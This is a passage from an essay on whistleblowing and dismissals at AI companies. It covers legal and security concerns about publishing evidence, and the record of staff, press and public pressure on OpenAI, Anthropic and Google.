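A dismissal often involves other people. Publishing the evidence against Ryan Beiermeister, for example, might also expose the colleague OpenAI said she had discriminated against. A private letter avoids most of this problem, and an investigator can publish findings without naming witnesses. A release signed by the company and the dismissed person helps less, because neither can waive a third person's privacy.

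A company that publishes a false and damaging claim about a former employee may face a defamation suit. Making the claim only to that person carries much less risk, because defamation generally requires someone else to hear it. An independent investigation gives the company better evidence that a public accusation is true. Vague accusations are legally safer but can still damage people's reputations.

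AI companies have a stronger security objection to sharing evidence than most employers do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. The paper suggests precautions such as secure reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens. A dismissal letter can identify a document by title and date without describing its contents, and statistics on reports need not reveal anything about a model.

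Employers also fear that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a safety concern first and then call the dismissal retaliation. The 90-day presumption of retaliation, which Ganz and Koch also favour, would make this easier. But they would combine it with California's rule that an employer wins if it proves it would have taken the same action without the complaint. A company could prove this with dated warnings from before the complaint, but it might lose an honest case if its managers never wrote down their doubts, which is another reason to record them.

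People will find it easier to believe that a company dismissed a critic for misconduct if it has kept and promoted several other employees who openly criticized it.

### Whether pressure changes what companies do

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that objections from staff, journalists and the public have a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort behind them. He says this is because many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who see them as the villains will leave and be hard to replace.

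OpenAI says it had found the problem with its exit agreements before Vox exposed it in 2024, but it began releasing former employees from their promises only after the article appeared. The company might have changed the agreements eventually, but publicity almost certainly made it act faster and more generously.

The evidence that AIWI's campaign shaped OpenAI's 2026 reporting policy is weaker. OpenAI at least partly adopted most of AIWI's recommendations, but it told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before it received them. California's SB 53, which set new rules on internal reporting, took effect the same month and may have influenced the policy more than the campaign did.

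After Coxon's resignation and the staff appeals that followed, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times. Dario Amodei then published his essay calling for a slower pace. These were only statements, and Altman's depended on what competitors did. Altman's promise that September to give outside evaluators more access led to signed agreements in November, but they offered less than Anthropic had given METR.

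Wiblin's recent example is a partial success. Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft federal bill that would have let only the Commerce Secretary, with the approval of a single federal court, halt the training of a dangerous model. The draft would also have cancelled many state safety rules. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin says the planned changes would let states set standards for evaluators, but states still could not stop a model's training.

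AIWI examined the cases of six named whistleblowers and found that each led to some change at the company. But these cases are famous, and warnings that achieve nothing are less likely to become famous. Some of the changes were also modest. In one case, the company updated certain safety features but kept the product on the market. In another, Google pushed out the researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on AI ethics. AIWI says her case helped lead to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit, though she did not get her job back.

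Staff pressure does not always favour more oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, reportedly because it believed he had misled directors, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he returned within days. Companies can also resist pressure to publish their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI campaigned for this, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

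Wiblin is right that outside pressure can work, and it seems to work best on documents that a company can rewrite quickly and outsiders can read. It has had less visible effect on decisions such as how fast to train the next model. It also depends on someone revealing the problem. OpenAI's exit papers and Anthropic's draft bill both became public through leaks, so outside pressure will weaken if employees become more afraid to talk.
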